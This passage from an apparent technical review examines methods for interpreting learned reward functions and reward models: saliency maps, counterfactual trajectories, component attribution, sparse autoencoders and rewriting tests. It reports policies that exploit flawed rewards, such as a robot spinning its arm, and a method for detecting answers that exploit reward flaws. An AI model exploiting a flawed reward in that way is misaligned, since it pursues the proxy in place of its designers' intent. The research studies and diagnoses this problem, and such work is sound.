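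The saliency maps correctly predicted which network's output would change, but not how much the change would affect a policy. Michaud and colleagues point out that these methods give the same importance to harmless changes in output, such as a change of scale, as to changes that alter the policy, such as a small one that reverses the order of the two best states.

### High accuracy with the wrong features

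In the gridworld, a wrong rule happened to produce good policies. Tien and colleagues found the opposite on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. They trained the rewards on 52,326 synthetic preferences. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Reward's test accuracy | Success, learned / true reward | Return under the learned reward, learned / true |
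|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% / 83% | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% / 99% | 277.2 / 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% / 97% | 16.6 / 10.3 |

The learned rewards gave higher returns to the less successful policies, so the failures came from the rewards rather than from policy training. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. A saliency map explains this behavior only when combined with the range of each input. The reward rose only slightly per unit of angular velocity, but spinning made the velocity very large. For example, a weight of 0.1 on a velocity of 50 adds 5 to the reward, whereas a weight of 2 on a distance that varies by 0.3 can change it by only 0.6.

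The feeding reward depended on the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. In the training data, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, where the two agree. A new policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, which lowered the signed difference further. A test input with the spoon behind the head would have exposed the error before anyone trained a policy.

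Removing inputs that don't affect the true reward greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, because the spoon's position is a relevant input that the network used wrongly. Removing relevant inputs can also hurt performance. When the food was removed from the feeding reward's inputs, the policy's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited observations still succeeded 99% of the time.

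### Comparing whole trajectories

Hand-made inputs take time to construct, and some could never occur. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, generate comparisons automatically. Their program starts from a state in a recorded trajectory, searches for an alternative course of action and shows the average reward of each. It favours alternatives that are similar to the original but have very different rewards.

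Wehner and colleagues tested the method on an AIRL reward for a gridworld in which an agent rescues people from a burning building. They trained a neural network on 800 of the pairs, rather than asking people to interpret them, and had it predict the rewards of new trajectories from 46 hand-chosen features. The correlation between predicted and actual rewards was at most 0.60. They suggest that the pairs may have covered too few situations or that the features lost information. They also note that the reward was noisy and often differed between apparently similar situations.

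Shaping could explain some of that noise. The two trajectories start in the same state but may end in different ones, so shaping can change which has the higher average. Requiring the same end state and comparing discounted sums would remove this effect.

### Looking inside a language reward model

*Sailing by the Stars*, a 2025 survey of learning from rewards, still lists the interpretability of reward models as an open challenge. Christian and colleagues' vocabulary scan ranks one-word answers, but longer answers differ in many ways at once, which makes it harder to tell which difference the reward responds to.

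One approach is to calculate how much each component of the network contributes to the reward. With a linear head, the reward is u·h, where u is the head's weight vector and h is the sum of the components' outputs, so a component's share of the reward is the dot product of u with its output. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether components with large shares also have large effects. He replaced one component's output on a preferred answer with its output on the rejected answer and measured how much the reward changed. In one comparison, the last fully connected layer had a share of 5.60 but almost no effect, while the first had an effect of 30.31.

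Across 64 components, the rank correlation between a component's share and the effect of intervening on it averaged −0.256 in one reward model and −0.027 in another. Each average covers only three answer pairs, so the exact values mean little, but shares are not a safe substitute for an intervention. The first layer's large effect doesn't explain the reward, because replacing that layer's output changes the input to every later layer.

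Sparse autoencoders instead approximate h as a sum of a few active features from a large learned dictionary, which turns the reward into a sum of feature contributions. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to find features related to safety, and tests them by using them to corrupt or clean the preference data. Beigi and colleagues look for features with unusually large contributions in answers that exploit a flaw in the reward. They report a precision above 90%, but the method needs examples of the flaw, so someone must already have noticed it.

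### Testing explanations by rewriting answers

Another approach treats the reward model as a black box and changes the text. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) alters answers along a fixed list of attributes and checks whether the model's preference changes. A language model asked to change one attribute of an answer may also change others, so *RATE* (2024) compares rewrites with rewrites of rewrites. Suppose a short answer scores 3, a longer rewrite scores 4.5, and a shortened version of that rewrite scores 4. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite gives an estimated length effect of 1.5, but this includes the effect of any polishing by the rewriter. Both rewrites have been polished, so comparing them gives a length effect of 0.5.

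*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose attributes instead of fixing them in advance. The model reads two answers and suggests behaviours that could explain why one scored higher. A rewriter then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the proposal is right, the first change should raise the reward and the second should lower it. He and colleagues use the results to train the language model to make better proposals.

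Across three reward models, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's proposals passed both tests, as did 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' proposals. If every rewrite raised or lowered the reward at random, 25% would pass. Because most proposals failed at least one test, even those from the trained explainers, an auditor should test a plausible explanation on rewritten answers before acting on it.
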